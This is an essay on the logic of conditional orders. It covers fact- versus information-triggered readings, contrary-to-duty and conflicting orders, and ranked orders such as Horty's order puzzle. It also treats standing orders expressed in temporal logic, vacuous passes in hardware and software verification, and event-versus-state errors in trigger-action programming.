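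### Not looking, being misled, false alarms and late news

Consider four lodgers who have each accepted the order about the window.

| What happens | Fact-triggered order | Information-triggered order |
|---|---|---|
| It rains, but Anna never looks outside | Violated | Untriggered |
| It rains, but Ben looks and sees no sign of it | Violated | Untriggered |
| It is dry, but Clara mistakes another noise for rain and closes the window | Untriggered | Satisfied, if good evidence is enough |
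| It rains, but Dan finds out only after it has stopped | Violated | Untriggered while it rained |

Anna is the most awkward case for the information-triggered reading. If her information triggers the order, she can prevent the condition from ever being met by keeping the curtains drawn, just as the waiter could avoid taking orders by unplugging the telephone. The test for preventing conditions works here too, since the householder would say no if Anna asked whether she might keep the curtains drawn to avoid finding out about the rain.

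The order therefore seems to come with an unstated instruction to check. Thomson's remark about people who give advice applies at least as well to people who have to act. A doctor who tells a nurse "if her temperature goes above 39, call me" expects him to take the patient's temperature. If he never does, he has failed the doctor, even if the patient's temperature never went above 39. In Fine's terms he hasn't *effectively* adopted the plan, because he would not have acted on it if the occasion had arisen.

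How much checking the speaker expects depends on how much effort it takes and how bad it would be to miss the condition. Anna should glance outside now and then, but she needn't sit up all night listening for rain. Some conditional orders require no checking. "Run if you see the tiger" doesn't require anyone to look for the tiger, and a shop assistant who has to apologise if a customer complains needn't ask every customer whether they are unhappy.

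Ben did check, but he looked only at the one part of the yard that has a roof over it, saw dry paving, and went back to his book. When the householder complains about the carpet, he can say, "I looked, and it seemed dry." That is a good excuse, but people offer excuses when they accept that something went wrong. If the order had never applied, he would have had nothing to excuse. So unless the wording points to the agent's information, as "see" and "might" do, it seems best to let the facts decide whether an order was violated and to use the agent's information to decide whether to blame him. The soldier with the sleeping pill also fits this view, since the bad weather itself, not the forecast, kept his order from being triggered.

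Clara heard the neighbour's hose on the roof, thought it was raining, and closed the window. If the order is fact-triggered, it wasn't triggered, and it doesn't forbid closing the window on a dry day. If it is information-triggered, whether she satisfied it depends on what counts as information. Kolodny and MacFarlane take a body of information to consist of known facts. Nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't, so on their view the order would not be triggered. If good evidence is enough, Clara satisfied the order. Either way, she had the right plan and acted on it, so the householder should be pleased with her.

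False alarms are a bigger problem when the required act is burdensome, as the soldiers' fires are. Speakers often deal with this by choosing a condition that the agent can hardly miss. "If the alarm sounds, leave the building" applies whenever the alarm sounds, whether or not there is a fire, so people who leave because burnt toast set it off have satisfied the order whichever reading we adopt. The agent's information about the condition then rarely differs from the facts. The drawbacks are that people sometimes evacuate needlessly, and that the order doesn't require them to leave if a fire starts and the alarm fails.

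Dan comes up from the cellar at six and finds a wet carpet under a clear sky. He now knows that it rained, but closing the window would do no good. So an information-triggered order applies only if the information arrives while there is still some point in obeying. If Dan had come up while it was still raining, he should have closed the window at once. Whether closing it then counted as satisfying the order late or as violating it would depend on how quickly the householder wanted him to act. If the order were to pay a bill, a day's delay might not matter.

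Charlow's traveller has to pack before she can see the weather, so she is bound to be in Dan's position. That is why her adviser adds an instruction for when she doesn't know what the weather will be. The householder could do the same for a lodger who is often out by saying, "If you're leaving and can't tell whether it will rain, close the window before you go."

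## Several conditional orders at once

The lodger who has to close the window when it rains probably has other orders, about the bins, the front door and the cat. He can usually deal with each separately. But one order may specify what he must do if he breaks another, two orders may require opposite actions under the same condition, or obeying one order may trigger a second that conflicts with a third.

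### Robbing Jones gently

Charlow's robbery example consists of two orders, "don't rob Jones" and "if you rob Jones, do it gently". The conditional one is a second-best order, which applies when somebody has broken another order. Logicians call such orders contrary-to-duty.

| Outcome | "Don't rob Jones" (both readings) | "If you rob him, do it gently" (two-valued) | "If you rob him, do it gently" (three-valued) |
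|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | Satisfied | Satisfied | Untriggered |
| Gentle robbery | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violent robbery | Violated | Violated | Violated |

On the two-valued reading, the second-best order rules out only violent robbery, which the ban on robbing Jones already rules out, so a speaker who has given the ban demands nothing more by adding the second-best order. Charlow finds this hard to believe, because the advice to be gentle isn't redundant even for somebody who is following the ban. He also anticipates the defence that an order to make it true that "either you don't rob Jones or you do it gently" might add something by offering a choice, as "have tea or coffee" does. But somebody who says "if you rob Jones, do it gently" is clearly not giving permission to rob him gently.

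A better defence for the two-valued theorist is that the second-best order is redundant only while the robber can still satisfy the ban. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, discusses a definition that suits this case. To find out what someone ought to do in given circumstances, we discard the orders that the circumstances rule out, keep as many of the others as we can, and see what they and the circumstances together imply. If the robbery is going ahead, we discard the ban. The remaining order, that if you rob Jones you do it gently, then implies that you must be gentle.

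Hansen nevertheless avoids the two-valued reading, because the same definition gives wrong results for other orders. Under the order "if the police stop you, show your driving licence", a driver who has no licence can make the conditional true only if the police don't stop her, so she would have to make sure they don't. Or suppose a man has to wear his best suit if it doesn't rain and a raincoat if it does, and the suit is at the laundry. He can satisfy the demand about the suit only if it rains, and if it rains he needs the raincoat, so he could conclude without checking the weather that he must wear a raincoat. The robbery example doesn't reveal this problem, because a robber who can't be gentle would conclude that he mustn't rob Jones, which happens to be true anyway.

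The three-valued reading distinguishes the two orders, because only the ban is satisfied when nobody robs Jones. But joining them gives the same order as "don't rob Jones", so the second-best order adds nothing. Under Vranas's rule for joining orders, violating either part violates the whole, so both kinds of robbery violate the joint order and only the absence of a robbery satisfies it.

On either reading, then, the two orders need separate entries in the record. The gentle robber has violated one order and satisfied the other, while the violent robber has violated both. The readings differ only about people who don't rob Jones. On the two-valued reading, all of these people have satisfied the order to be gentle with him.

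Some groups of orders cover both what to do if one of them is obeyed and what to do if it is disobeyed. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, discusses an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which we can put as three orders: go and help your neighbours; if you go, tell them you're coming; if you don't go, don't tell them. A woman who has decided not to go might still reason that she should tell them she's coming, because she is under orders to go and going would require her to tell them. But then they would wait for help that isn't coming. In Parent's view, her duty to help remains in force but is no longer a reason for telling them, because the fact that she isn't going is a stronger reason not to.

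Her mistake was to follow a chain of orders as if she had already obeyed the first one. Logicians disagree about whether such chains are legitimate. Hansen reports a defence on which, in this case, she ought to go *and* tell the neighbours. Taking only "tell them" from that is like taking only "jump" from "put on your parachute and jump".

### Killing her gently

The philosopher James Forrester found a further problem with second-best duties, which Fine restates for orders. Someone tells his "criminal buddy" to kill his rival gently if he kills her at all. Killing her gently includes killing her, so the order seems to include another, "if you kill her, kill her".

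Fine finds it hard to avoid this by requiring only whatever would make the killing gentle, because that is hard to specify without including the killing itself. He also doesn't think we can simply ban orders whose condition overlaps with the required act, such as "go to the meeting if you go", since that would ban the order to kill gently too. Instead, he lets "do X if you do X" follow from any order. He thinks this does no harm, because the order requires nothing else once the agent has done X. He calls this approach an "evasion" of the puzzle and doesn't claim that it matches how people ordinarily use such orders.

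The order is harmless in that nobody can violate it. On the two-valued reading, everybody always satisfies it. On the three-valued reading, killers satisfy it, and it isn't triggered for anyone else. It is odd to credit a killer with satisfying an order by killing, but this doesn't excuse him for violating the order not to kill.

The danger is in dropping the "if" and concluding, once the man has decided to kill his rival, that he is under an order to kill her. Fine leaves inferences that mix facts with orders to a later part of his work. Hansen discusses a similar worry about "if you hit someone, apologise to him". On some definitions, given that you hit someone, what ought to be the case includes both the apology and the blow. He answers that no order requires the blow. The "ought" sentence only describes what must be true if you satisfy every triggered order in those circumstances, which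 include your having hit someone.

That answer works for the killing too. Charlow gives an independent example of why we can't always detach part of an order. A film director who says "put the stunt double in a protective suit and light him on fire" hasn't told anyone to light him on fire whether or not he's wearing the suit. Similarly, "kill her" is only part of the order to kill her gently if at all.

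### Opposite orders about one window

Charlow disagrees with Vranas about the pair of orders "if you turn the air conditioning on, shut the window" and "if you turn the air conditioning on, do not shut the window".

| Air conditioning | Window | "If on, shut it" | "If on, don't shut it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Shut | Satisfied | Violated |
| On | Open | Violated | Satisfied |
| Off | Either | Untriggered | Untriggered |

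Vranas calls a set of orders inconsistent if and only if at least one of them must be violated, whatever happens. Leaving the air conditioning off violates neither order, so the pair is consistent by this definition. The pair is also consistent on the two-valued reading, since leaving the air conditioning off satisfies both orders, and together they amount to a ban on turning it on. Charlow thinks it is plainly wrong to call the pair consistent. He writes that the orders are inconsistent "in all of the ways that count" and that no argument could persuade him otherwise.

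Vranas has a good reason for not using a simpler test, which would count orders as inconsistent if nobody could satisfy them all. "If it rains, close the window" and "if it's dry, leave it open" don't conflict, but on the three-valued reading nobody could satisfy both, because only one is triggered at a time.

Vranas defends his test with an exam example. The instructions tell students to answer three of the five questions, to answer question 3 if they answer both 1 and 2, and not to answer question 3 if they answer both 1 and 2. A student complains that this is inconsistent. The examiner can reply that the student can comply by not answering 1 and 2 together, which leaves seven of the ten possible choices of three questions. Vranas admits that the instructions are not as straightforward as they could be, and compares them to telling students to answer as many questions as there are prime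 numbers between 10 and 20.

Vranas's formal argument, which he illustrates with an example about hugging and kissing, starts from the premise that adding orders can't remove an inconsistency. Suppose we add "if you leave the air conditioning off, shut the window" to the original pair. Combined with "if you turn it on, shut the window", this amounts to "shut the window". Vranas considers that consistent with the remaining order, "if you turn it on, don't shut the window", because someone could shut the window and leave the air conditioning off. If the three orders are consistent, so is the original pair.

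Charlow replies that, as far as he can tell, this only restates the claim that a person can avoid violating both orders. He seems to be right. "Shut the window, but if you turn the air conditioning on, don't shut it" sounds fine because we hear the second part as an exception to the first. A speaker who makes that exception no longer wants the window shut when the air conditioning is on, so she has withdrawn one of the original orders. If she isn't making an exception, her orders clash whenever the air conditioning is on, just as the original pair did.

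Charlow's own test is also unreliable. Under it, two conditionals are plainly inconsistent if they have the same condition and incompatible consequents. But a detective might say, "If the butler did it, he was in the house at nine. But if the butler did it, he was out buying poison at nine." She is showing that the butler didn't do it, not contradicting herself. In the same way, a landlord who gives both orders about the window may be telling his tenant to leave the air conditioning alone.

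Elsewhere Charlow names three signs that orders are inconsistent: anyone who issues both is open to the charge of inconsistency, so is anyone who accepts both, and two people who issue one each disagree about what the hearer is to do. The landlord example shows that the first sign needn't be present. Whether the second is present depends on what accepting an order involves. A tenant can respect both orders by resolving never to turn on the air conditioning. But if he needs a plan of Fine's kind, which assigns an action to every situation, no action he plans for when the air conditioning is on will comply with both. Charlow's case is strongest for the third sign, disagreement. If a mother tells her son "if you turn the air conditioning on, shut the window" and his father says "if you turn it on, don't shut the window", they disagree about what he should do with the air conditioning on, even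 if he never turns it on.

Vranas calls orders "fully consistent" if the order formed by joining them can be satisfied, and "semi-consistent" if it can't be satisfied but needn't be violated. The air-conditioning pair is only semi-consistent. This description is useful, but the person who has to follow the orders also needs to know whether he can avoid violating either of them without doing something the speaker would object to. "If it rains, close the window" and "if it rains, don't close it" are also semi-consistent, because it may stay dry, but a lodger can't control the weather. A waiter with opposite orders about what to do when a customer calls could avoid violating either by unplugging the telephone, but the owner would be unlikely to accept that.

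### A captain, a major and a colonel

Opposite orders often come from different people. Vranas discusses an example by the philosopher Charles Hamblin, in which one sergeant tells a private to leave the room and another tells him not to. The private doesn't know whom to obey, because neither sergeant outranks the other. The private would know if one of them were a major. But when orders are conditional, rank doesn't always determine which one to follow, as John Horty's "order puzzle" shows.

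*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) sets out the puzzle. It is winter, and Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superior officers. The Captain, who dislikes the cold, has ordered that "during the winter, the heat should be turned on". The Major, who wants to save energy, has ordered that "during the winter, the window should not be opened". The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm and doesn't care about energy, has ordered that "whenever the heat is on, the window should be opened".

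| Heating | Window | Captain's order | Major's order | Colonel's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| On | Shut | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Off | Open | Violated | Violated | Untriggered |
| Off | Shut | Violated | Satisfied | Untriggered |

O'Reilly has to disobey somebody. He has no reason to leave the heating off and open the window, because that would violate two orders when he could violate just one. Each of the other three outcomes results from a method logicians have proposed for ranked orders.

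The method that Liao and colleagues call Greedy applies the highest-ranking order that is already triggered, then repeats. At the start, winter triggers the Major's order and the Captain's, so O'Reilly keeps the window shut and then turns the heating on. Turning the heating on triggers the Colonel's order, which O'Reilly can't follow without undoing what he has already settled. He therefore disobeys the highest-ranking officer of the three, which is surely wrong.

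In a more careful method, Reduction, we first guess the result. We then treat every order the guess would trigger as unconditional, apply these orders from highest rank to lowest, and accept the guess only if the same result comes out. If we guess that the heating is on and the window open, all three orders are triggered. The Colonel's order opens the window, the Major's order to keep it shut fails because it conflicts with the Colonel's, and the Captain's order turns the heating on, which matches the guess. If we guess that the heating is on and the window shut, all three orders are triggered again, but the window comes out open, so we reject the guess. Under Reduction, O'Reilly should therefore turn the heating on, open the window and disobey the Major, which is the outcome Horty defends.

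Hansen would have O'Reilly disobey the Captain. His method considers the orders from the highest rank down and keeps each one if the agent can still avoid violating it and all the orders already kept. O'Reilly can avoid violating both the Colonel's order and the Major's by leaving the heating off and the window shut. Adding the Captain's order would make a violation certain, so Hansen drops it. Liao and colleagues work out that O'Reilly then has a duty to keep the window shut and no duty to turn the heating on.

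No officer has told O'Reilly to leave the heating off. One could argue that the Colonel's order implies it when the window is shut, but Liao and colleagues set such interpretations aside. For Hansen's purposes, it is enough that leaving the heating off is the only way O'Reilly can respect the two senior officers.

### Can O'Reilly leave the heating off?

Horty argues from the rules of a court-martial. Suppose the only acceptable excuse for disobeying an order is that obeying it would, in the situation, involve disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If O'Reilly turns the heating on and opens the window, he has disobeyed only the Major, and he can say that shutting the window would have meant disobeying the Colonel.

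Hansen accepts the rule about excuses but thinks Horty applies it to the wrong moment. Before O'Reilly touches the heating, he can obey the Major without disobeying the Colonel. Their orders conflict only if he obeys the Captain. Hansen therefore thinks the Captain's order is the one O'Reilly may disobey, since following it "involves" violating an order from somebody more senior.

The rule about excuses therefore doesn't settle which of them is right. If we take it as settled that the heating is on, O'Reilly has an excuse for opening the window. If we don't, he could have obeyed both the Major and the Colonel by disobeying the Captain, and a captain's order is no excuse for disobeying a major. There would be no disagreement if the heating were already on and O'Reilly couldn't turn it off, since he would then have to open the window because the Colonel outranks the Major. The disagreement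 is only about whether he may disobey the Captain to keep the Colonel's condition from arising.

Liao and colleagues offer another view of the disagreement, based on the strength of arguments. The argument for opening the window has two links, the Captain's order to turn the heating on and the Colonel's order to open the window when it is on. If an argument is as strong as its last link, this one has the Colonel's authority and overrides the Major's order, as Horty wants. If it is only as strong as its weakest link, it has the Captain's authority and the Major's order overrides it. The weakest-link principle alone gives the result of the Greedy method, because it leaves the Captain's order in force and the heating on. To get Hansen's result, Liao and colleagues also have to reject every argument that relies on the Captain's order, including the simple argument for turning on the heating.

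Hansen's best objection to the guessing method is that it lets a junior officer get around a senior officer's order. With only the Major's and Colonel's orders in force, O'Reilly has to keep the window shut. Once the Captain, the lowest-ranking of the three, orders the heating on, O'Reilly has to open it. A captain who wanted fresh air couldn't overrule the Major by ordering the window open, but on Horty's view he could get the same result by ordering the heating on.

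The guessing method can also fail to give any answer, and Hansen says this happens with Horty's version too. Suppose a doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends tell you to go out without a scarf, and your aunt asks you to write her a letter, with the doctor ranked highest and your aunt lowest. If we guess that you follow your friends' order, you go out, which triggers the doctor's order, and that overrides theirs. If we guess that you don't follow it, nothing requires you to go out, so the doctor's order isn't triggered and nothing overrides your friends' order. Each guess leads to a result that contradicts it, so the method doesn't even require you to write to your aunt, though the letter has nothing to do with the scarf. Hansen's method keeps the doctor's and aunt's orders and drops your friends'.

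Hansen's other examples appeal to intuition. Suppose your mother tells you "if you drink anything, then don't drive", your best friend asks you to do the driving if you go to the party, and an acquaintance asks you to have a drink if you go. Your mother's wishes matter most to you and the acquaintance's least. These orders have the same structure as O'Reilly's, but it seems obvious that you should stay sober and drive. In another example, a factory sign gives the Director's order to press the red button if the light flashes. The foreman tells a trainee never to press it, and a colleague suggests making the light flash for fun. If the trainee short-circuits the light and then presses the button, he can point out that the Director outranks the foreman, but he will probably lose his job. Hansen thinks the colleague's instruction would have to rank at least as high as the foreman's to justify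 what the trainee did, as it might in an emergency.

These examples aren't quite neutral, since short-circuiting a light for fun is a bad idea whatever anyone has ordered. The Captain's order is reasonable, and O'Reilly's solution leaves him cold all winter. Still, Hansen seems right about O'Reilly. The Colonel wants not to be too warm, so he has no reason to mind if the heating stays off, and the Major would be delighted. Only the Captain would object, and the other two outrank him.

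The answer changes if the senior person wants the condition to hold. Suppose the owner of a restaurant tells a waiter to take the order if a customer calls, the shift manager tells him not to leave the kitchen, and a colleague asks him to plug in the telephone, which is outside the kitchen. Hansen has said that individuals may choose whether to trigger an order and then satisfy it or never to trigger it, and that logic does not decide this for them. If the waiter may choose freely, he can leave the telephone unplugged and stay in the kitchen, disobeying only his colleague. The owner would be furious, because her order came with an unstated instruction to keep the telephone working. If we add that instruction to the list at the owner's rank, Hansen's method gives the sensible answer that the waiter should leave the kitchen to plug in the telephone, go back, and come out again when a customer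 calls.

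## Standing orders that apply on many occasions

A householder going out for the afternoon who says "if it rains, close the window" has given a one-off order, which lapses when she comes home. If she says it to a lodger on the day he moves in, she probably means "whenever it rains, close the window", and the order covers every rainy day of his stay. Fine's two umbrella orders differ in the same way, and his formal theory can represent either kind. In a one-off order, the condition and the act are a particular situation and action, such as this afternoon's rain and one closing of the window. In a standing order, they are types of situation and action, which can recur.

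In *The Logic of Commands*, Rescher (1966) set out to study commands as rigorously as logicians already studied statements. His symbolism has two basic patterns, the standing order and the "when-next" command. "The next time it rains, close the window" is a when-next command, and it no longer applies after the first rainy day. Rescher concludes that a logic of commands has to represent time, because an operator that simply turns a statement into a command cannot express either pattern.

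### One lapse is enough

Suppose the lodger's order runs through June. If he leaves the window open in the rain on the 4th, he has violated the order, and nothing he does later can change that. Closing the window in the rain that day would not yet satisfy the order, because it may rain again on the 5th, and we can't know that he got through the month without a lapse until it ends. Similarly, one late train refutes the general statement "every train in June ran on time", but nobody can confirm the statement before July.

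Rescher bases his theory on the termination of commands because he finds obedience too bound up with intention to be a good starting point. He counts a conditional command as automatically terminated if its condition never arises, so a command can terminate without anyone carrying it out. An order with no end date may take a very long time to terminate, and he says that a standing order "only becomes terminated posthumously".

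It is better to treat a standing order as giving a separate order on each occasion than as a single demand for a perfect month. The lodger failed to close the window on the 4th, but he still has to close it when it rains on the 5th. If the order were a single demand, he would have no reason to, since he could no longer meet it. A few standing orders do lose their point after one lapse. "Whenever Emma asks what she is getting for her birthday, say you don't know" is useless once someone has told her. The window order keeps its point because the householder still wants a dry carpet on the 5th, even if it got wet on the 4th.

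Under Vranas's rule for joining orders, a single lapse violates the order for the whole month. The result is therefore the same for a lodger who forgot once and a lodger who never closed the window. The householder has to count the lapses to tell the two apart.

### Scoring thirty days

Suppose it rains on six days in June, and the lodger closes the window on five of them. A second lodger, in a similar room, never closes his.

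| | Triggered days only | All days, with dry days counted as satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the window on five of the six rainy days | 5 of 6 (83%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Never closes the window | 0 of 6 (0%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

The second column, which follows the two-valued reading, makes a lodger who completely ignores the order look fairly reliable. His score also changes with the weather, although his behaviour doesn't. He would score 29 of 30 in a month with one rainy day and 10 of 30 in a month with twenty.

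A two-valued theorist doesn't have to recommend this score. She can say that dry days satisfy the order and still leave them out when assessing how the lodger responds to rain. The larger figure is the number of days the carpet stayed dry, which may matter to a householder deciding whether to replace it. But only the rainy days are relevant to whether she can rely on the lodger the next time it rains.

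Even 5 of 6 is weak evidence, because it covers only six occasions. A lodger who remembers the window two times out of three would do at least that well in about 35% of months with six occasions. If June is dry, the score is 0 of 0, which isn't a percentage. The householder should then record that the order was never triggered, rather than count dry days as successes and give the lodger 30 of 30.

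Both scores depend on what counts as an occasion. If two showers fall on the same day and the lodger closes the window for only one, the householder has to decide whether that was one occasion or two. Counting dry periods adds another problem, because the score then rises as the periods get shorter. June has 720 hours, so a lodger who ignores six one-hour showers scores 714 out of 720, or 99%.

### Writing the order in temporal logic

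Computer scientists write standing requirements in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to the ordinary logic of statements. In linear temporal logic, time is an endless sequence of moments. If r stands for "it is raining" and c for "the window is closed", then "Always, if it is raining, then eventually the window is closed" is written G(r → F c), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

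| Symbol | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G | Always | What follows holds now and at every later moment |
| → | If … then | The material conditional |
| F | Eventually | What follows holds now or at some later moment |
| X | Next | What follows holds at the next moment |
| U | Until | The first part holds at every moment until the second part does, and the second part does hold at some point |

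*A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (Ben-David and Kupferman, 2013) uses a formula of the same form for a machine in which every request must eventually be followed by a "ready" signal. The formula suits the order about the window less well, because "eventually" sets no time limit. A lodger who ignores the rain in June can still comply by closing the window in September, and doing so once counts for every shower since June. No finite record could show that he had violated the order, since he might always close the window later. So one lapse violates a standing order only if the order has a deadline.

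*Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) discusses a circuit that takes three clock cycles to multiply two numbers. The requirements on it naturally have the form "always, if p, then q three steps later", which in linear temporal logic is G(p → XXX q). That form fits a circuit that produces its result at a fixed time, but a lodger may close the window before the deadline, so we can write his order as G(r → F≤3 c), where F≤3 means "now or within the next three moments". If the moments are ten minutes apart, he has half an hour to close it.

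To include an end date, let e stand for "the order ends" and write the order as (r → F≤3 c) W e. The order then applies at every moment until it ends. Logicians define W as a weaker form of "until", which allows for the possibility that e never happens. The ordinary "until", written U, requires e to happen at some point, so with U the lodger would violate the order if nobody ever ended it.

The same formula covers revocation if e includes the householder saying "don't bother about the window any more", although the lodger knows in advance when his lease ends but not when she will change her mind. In either case, if it starts to rain ten minutes before the order ends, the lodger must still close the window within the full half hour. If the householder wants to release him from that as well, she needs (r → F≤3 (c ∨ e)) W e, in which the end of the order discharges him just as closing the window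 would. Under both formulas, revoking the order does not undo an earlier violation.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Because the arrow is the material conditional, G(r → F≤3 c) is true if it never rains. Engineers who verify computer hardware run into this regularly. They use a model checker, a program that checks whether a formula holds in every possible run of a mathematical model of a design. If the formula fails, the program produces a run in which it fails, but Ben-David and Kupferman note that most tools give no further information if it holds. An engineer can then easily miss a vacuous pass, in which a formula such as "every request is eventually followed by a ready signal" holds only because the model never sends a request.

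A vacuous pass of this kind is more worrying than an order about rain that isn't triggered in a dry June, because the model checker has covered every possible run, so the condition can't arise. Similarly, an order triggered by a rain sensor could never apply if the sensor were installed under a porch roof.

Beer and colleagues gave the first formal method for detecting vacuous passes. They strengthen the formula and check it again. The two most natural ways to strengthen G(request → F ready) give very different information.

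| Change | Resulting formula | What it means if the design still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "ready" with something always false | G(not request) | There are never any requests |
| Replace "request" with something always true | G F ready | The ready signal keeps coming, whether or not there are requests |

Beer and colleagues' method changes one selected part of each formula and works only for formulas of certain forms. Kupferman and Vardi extended the approach to a much wider range of formulas and to every part of each. To see how much this extension adds, Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 models. The models passed 470 of them, and checking every part showed that 100 of these passes (21%) were vacuous in some respect. Beer and colleagues' method, which applied to 411 of the 588 formulas, detected 34 vacuous passes.

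Beer and colleagues' narrower method can miss problems that the thorough check finds. For the multiplier, it reported no problem with a formula that requires, roughly, that if valid numbers go in at the start, a valid number comes out. Under the thorough check, the design still passed after 20 of 24 changes to that formula. Purandare and Somenzi traced this to an input that nobody had set, a possible overflow error in part of the result, and an output that was always valid regardless of the input.

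A system can pass a requirement vacuously without being faulty. Ben-David and Kupferman discuss the requirement that whenever a car approaches a traffic light, the light eventually turns green. Many traffic lights turn green at regular intervals even when no car is waiting, so they pass vacuously but work properly. When too many warnings about vacuous passes are of this kind, designers start to ignore all of them.

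To fix this, they rank the warnings by probability. They imagine a random run in which each basic statement has a one-half chance of being true at each moment. The chance of no request in the first n moments is (1/2)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so G(not request) has probability 0. G F ready has probability 1, because a signal that comes on at random half the time will certainly keep coming on. The less likely the stricter formula is to hold by chance, the more suspicious it is that the design satisfies it. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, go further and look only for conditions that never arise, including sequences of events over time. In their experience, such failures always pointed to a real problem.

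A lodger who closes the window every evening out of habit resembles the traffic light. He may score 6 of 6 on rainy evenings, and the householder has nothing to complain about. But his score doesn't show that he pays attention to the rain. She would learn more by comparing it with what he does on dry evenings.

A program can also pass vacuously. Programmers can state a precondition, which must hold when a piece of code starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Together they work like a standing order that applies every time the code runs. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of specifications written by language models, points out that if the precondition can never hold, every program meets the specification. Every program also meets it if the postcondition is always true, as in telling the lodger that whenever it rains, the window must be either open or closed.

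A specification may also omit the required act. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solutions to 164 programming problems in a language whose verifier can prove that code meets its specification. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to anything in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn that these figures describe the form of the solutions, not how many are vacuous, since a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to anything outside itself.

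Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found the same fault in the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. They call a check vacuous if it can pass because the thing it checks is absent, and they found 47 such checks in their own code after it had shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a pattern built from its list of genuine ones. It therefore never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that wasn't on the list, and "every citation found is genuine" was true despite the false citation.

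Another way to test a check is to keep it the same and put faults into the design. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) put 20 artificial faults at a time into hardware designs and counted how many were caught by checks that a language model had written. The model was then given the missed faults and wrote stricter checks. For six of seven designs, the final checks caught between 90% and 100% of the usable faults. For the seventh, a memory controller, they caught only 36.8%, because some of the faults affected timing in ways that had no visible effect within the period examined. So a missed fault doesn't always mean a weak check. Similarly, a fire drill triggers the order to leave the building without waiting for a fire.

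### Rain starting and rain falling

"If it rains" can refer to a momentary event, the rain starting, or to a lasting state, the rain falling. The difference seldom matters for a one-off order, but a standing order can give different results depending on whether the event or the state triggers it.

| What happens | "When it starts to rain, close the window" | "While it is raining, keep the window closed" |
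|---|---|---|
| Rain starts, and the lodger closes the window until it stops | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Rain starts, and he closes the window but opens it again an hour later, still in the rain | Satisfied | Violated |
| It is already raining when he receives the order, and he leaves the window open | Untriggered | Violated |

Temporal logic can express the start of rain as a moment without rain followed by one with rain. The event version is then G((¬r ∧ X r) → X F≤3 c), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

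Many people now write such rules for machines. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let users without programming experience connect a trigger to an action, for example to switch on a lamp at sunset. Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, argued that earlier work on these services had neglected the difference between events and states. They also distinguished instantaneous actions, such as sending a message, from extended actions, which take time and then finish, and from sustained actions, such as keeping a lamp on. In their two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a particular behaviour.

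A common error is to use a state where an event is needed. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, cite the rule "if I come within 1 mile of a pizza shop, order me a pizza". A human assistant would order one pizza, but the system checks its rules repeatedly and orders another at each check while the user is still within a mile of the shop.

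Zancanaro and colleagues tested whether better wording would help. They showed 30 psychology students with no programming experience six scenarios about an automated house. In one scenario, the windows were meant to close when it rained and to open afterwards if somebody was at home. Half of the rules that each student saw used only "if", and the rest used "when" for events and "while" for states. The students predicted the outcome correctly 79% of the time with "when" and "while", and 64% with "if". Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the two wordings, so they gave little sign of noticing that "if" had misled them.

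The experiment also compared two explanations of the system. Half of the students read that it checks its rules repeatedly, and the other half read only how the rules were built. The first group did somewhat better overall, 76% against 68%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference was larger for faulty rules written with "if", which 7 of 15 students in the first group and 2 of 15 in the second answered correctly. The groups were small, so this only weakly suggests that knowing about the repetition helps.

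A later study casts doubt on whether "when" helps on its own. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, found that 85 non-programmers tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when" may not help people tell events from states any better than "if" does. Perhaps the students in the earlier experiment benefited from seeing "when" and "while" side by side, or mainly from "while". English speakers also say "when it's raining, keep the window closed", so "when" doesn't rule out a state.

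The opposite error is to rely on too few events. A rule that closes the window when rain starts will do nothing if somebody opens the window during a storm. The rule also needs to run when the window is opened, and check whether it is raining. Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, built a tool that analyses a rule's actions to work out which triggers it needs, and tested it on 96 rules that users had written for their own homes. A lodger doesn't need such a tool, because he can see that the householder wants the rain kept out, whether the rain or the open window came first.

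### Exceptions nobody mentioned

Someone who says "if it rains, take an umbrella" may not want to say "if it rains and there is a strong wind, take an umbrella", since the wind would turn the umbrella inside out. On what Fine calls the indefeasible reading, the first order includes the second, because it covers rain of every kind. On the defeasible reading it doesn't, because the order doesn't apply to rain that comes with "countervailing circumstances", such as a strong wind. Fine considers this the most important of his distinctions between ways of understanding conditional orders.

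The formulas above are all indefeasible. If G(r → F≤3 c) is true, it stays true when r is replaced with "it is raining and there is a smell of gas". A householder who wants an exception for gas has to write it into the condition. She could try to list every exception in advance, or every combination of circumstances in which the order applies. Fine thinks this is sometimes possible but usually isn't, which is why people need defeasible orders.

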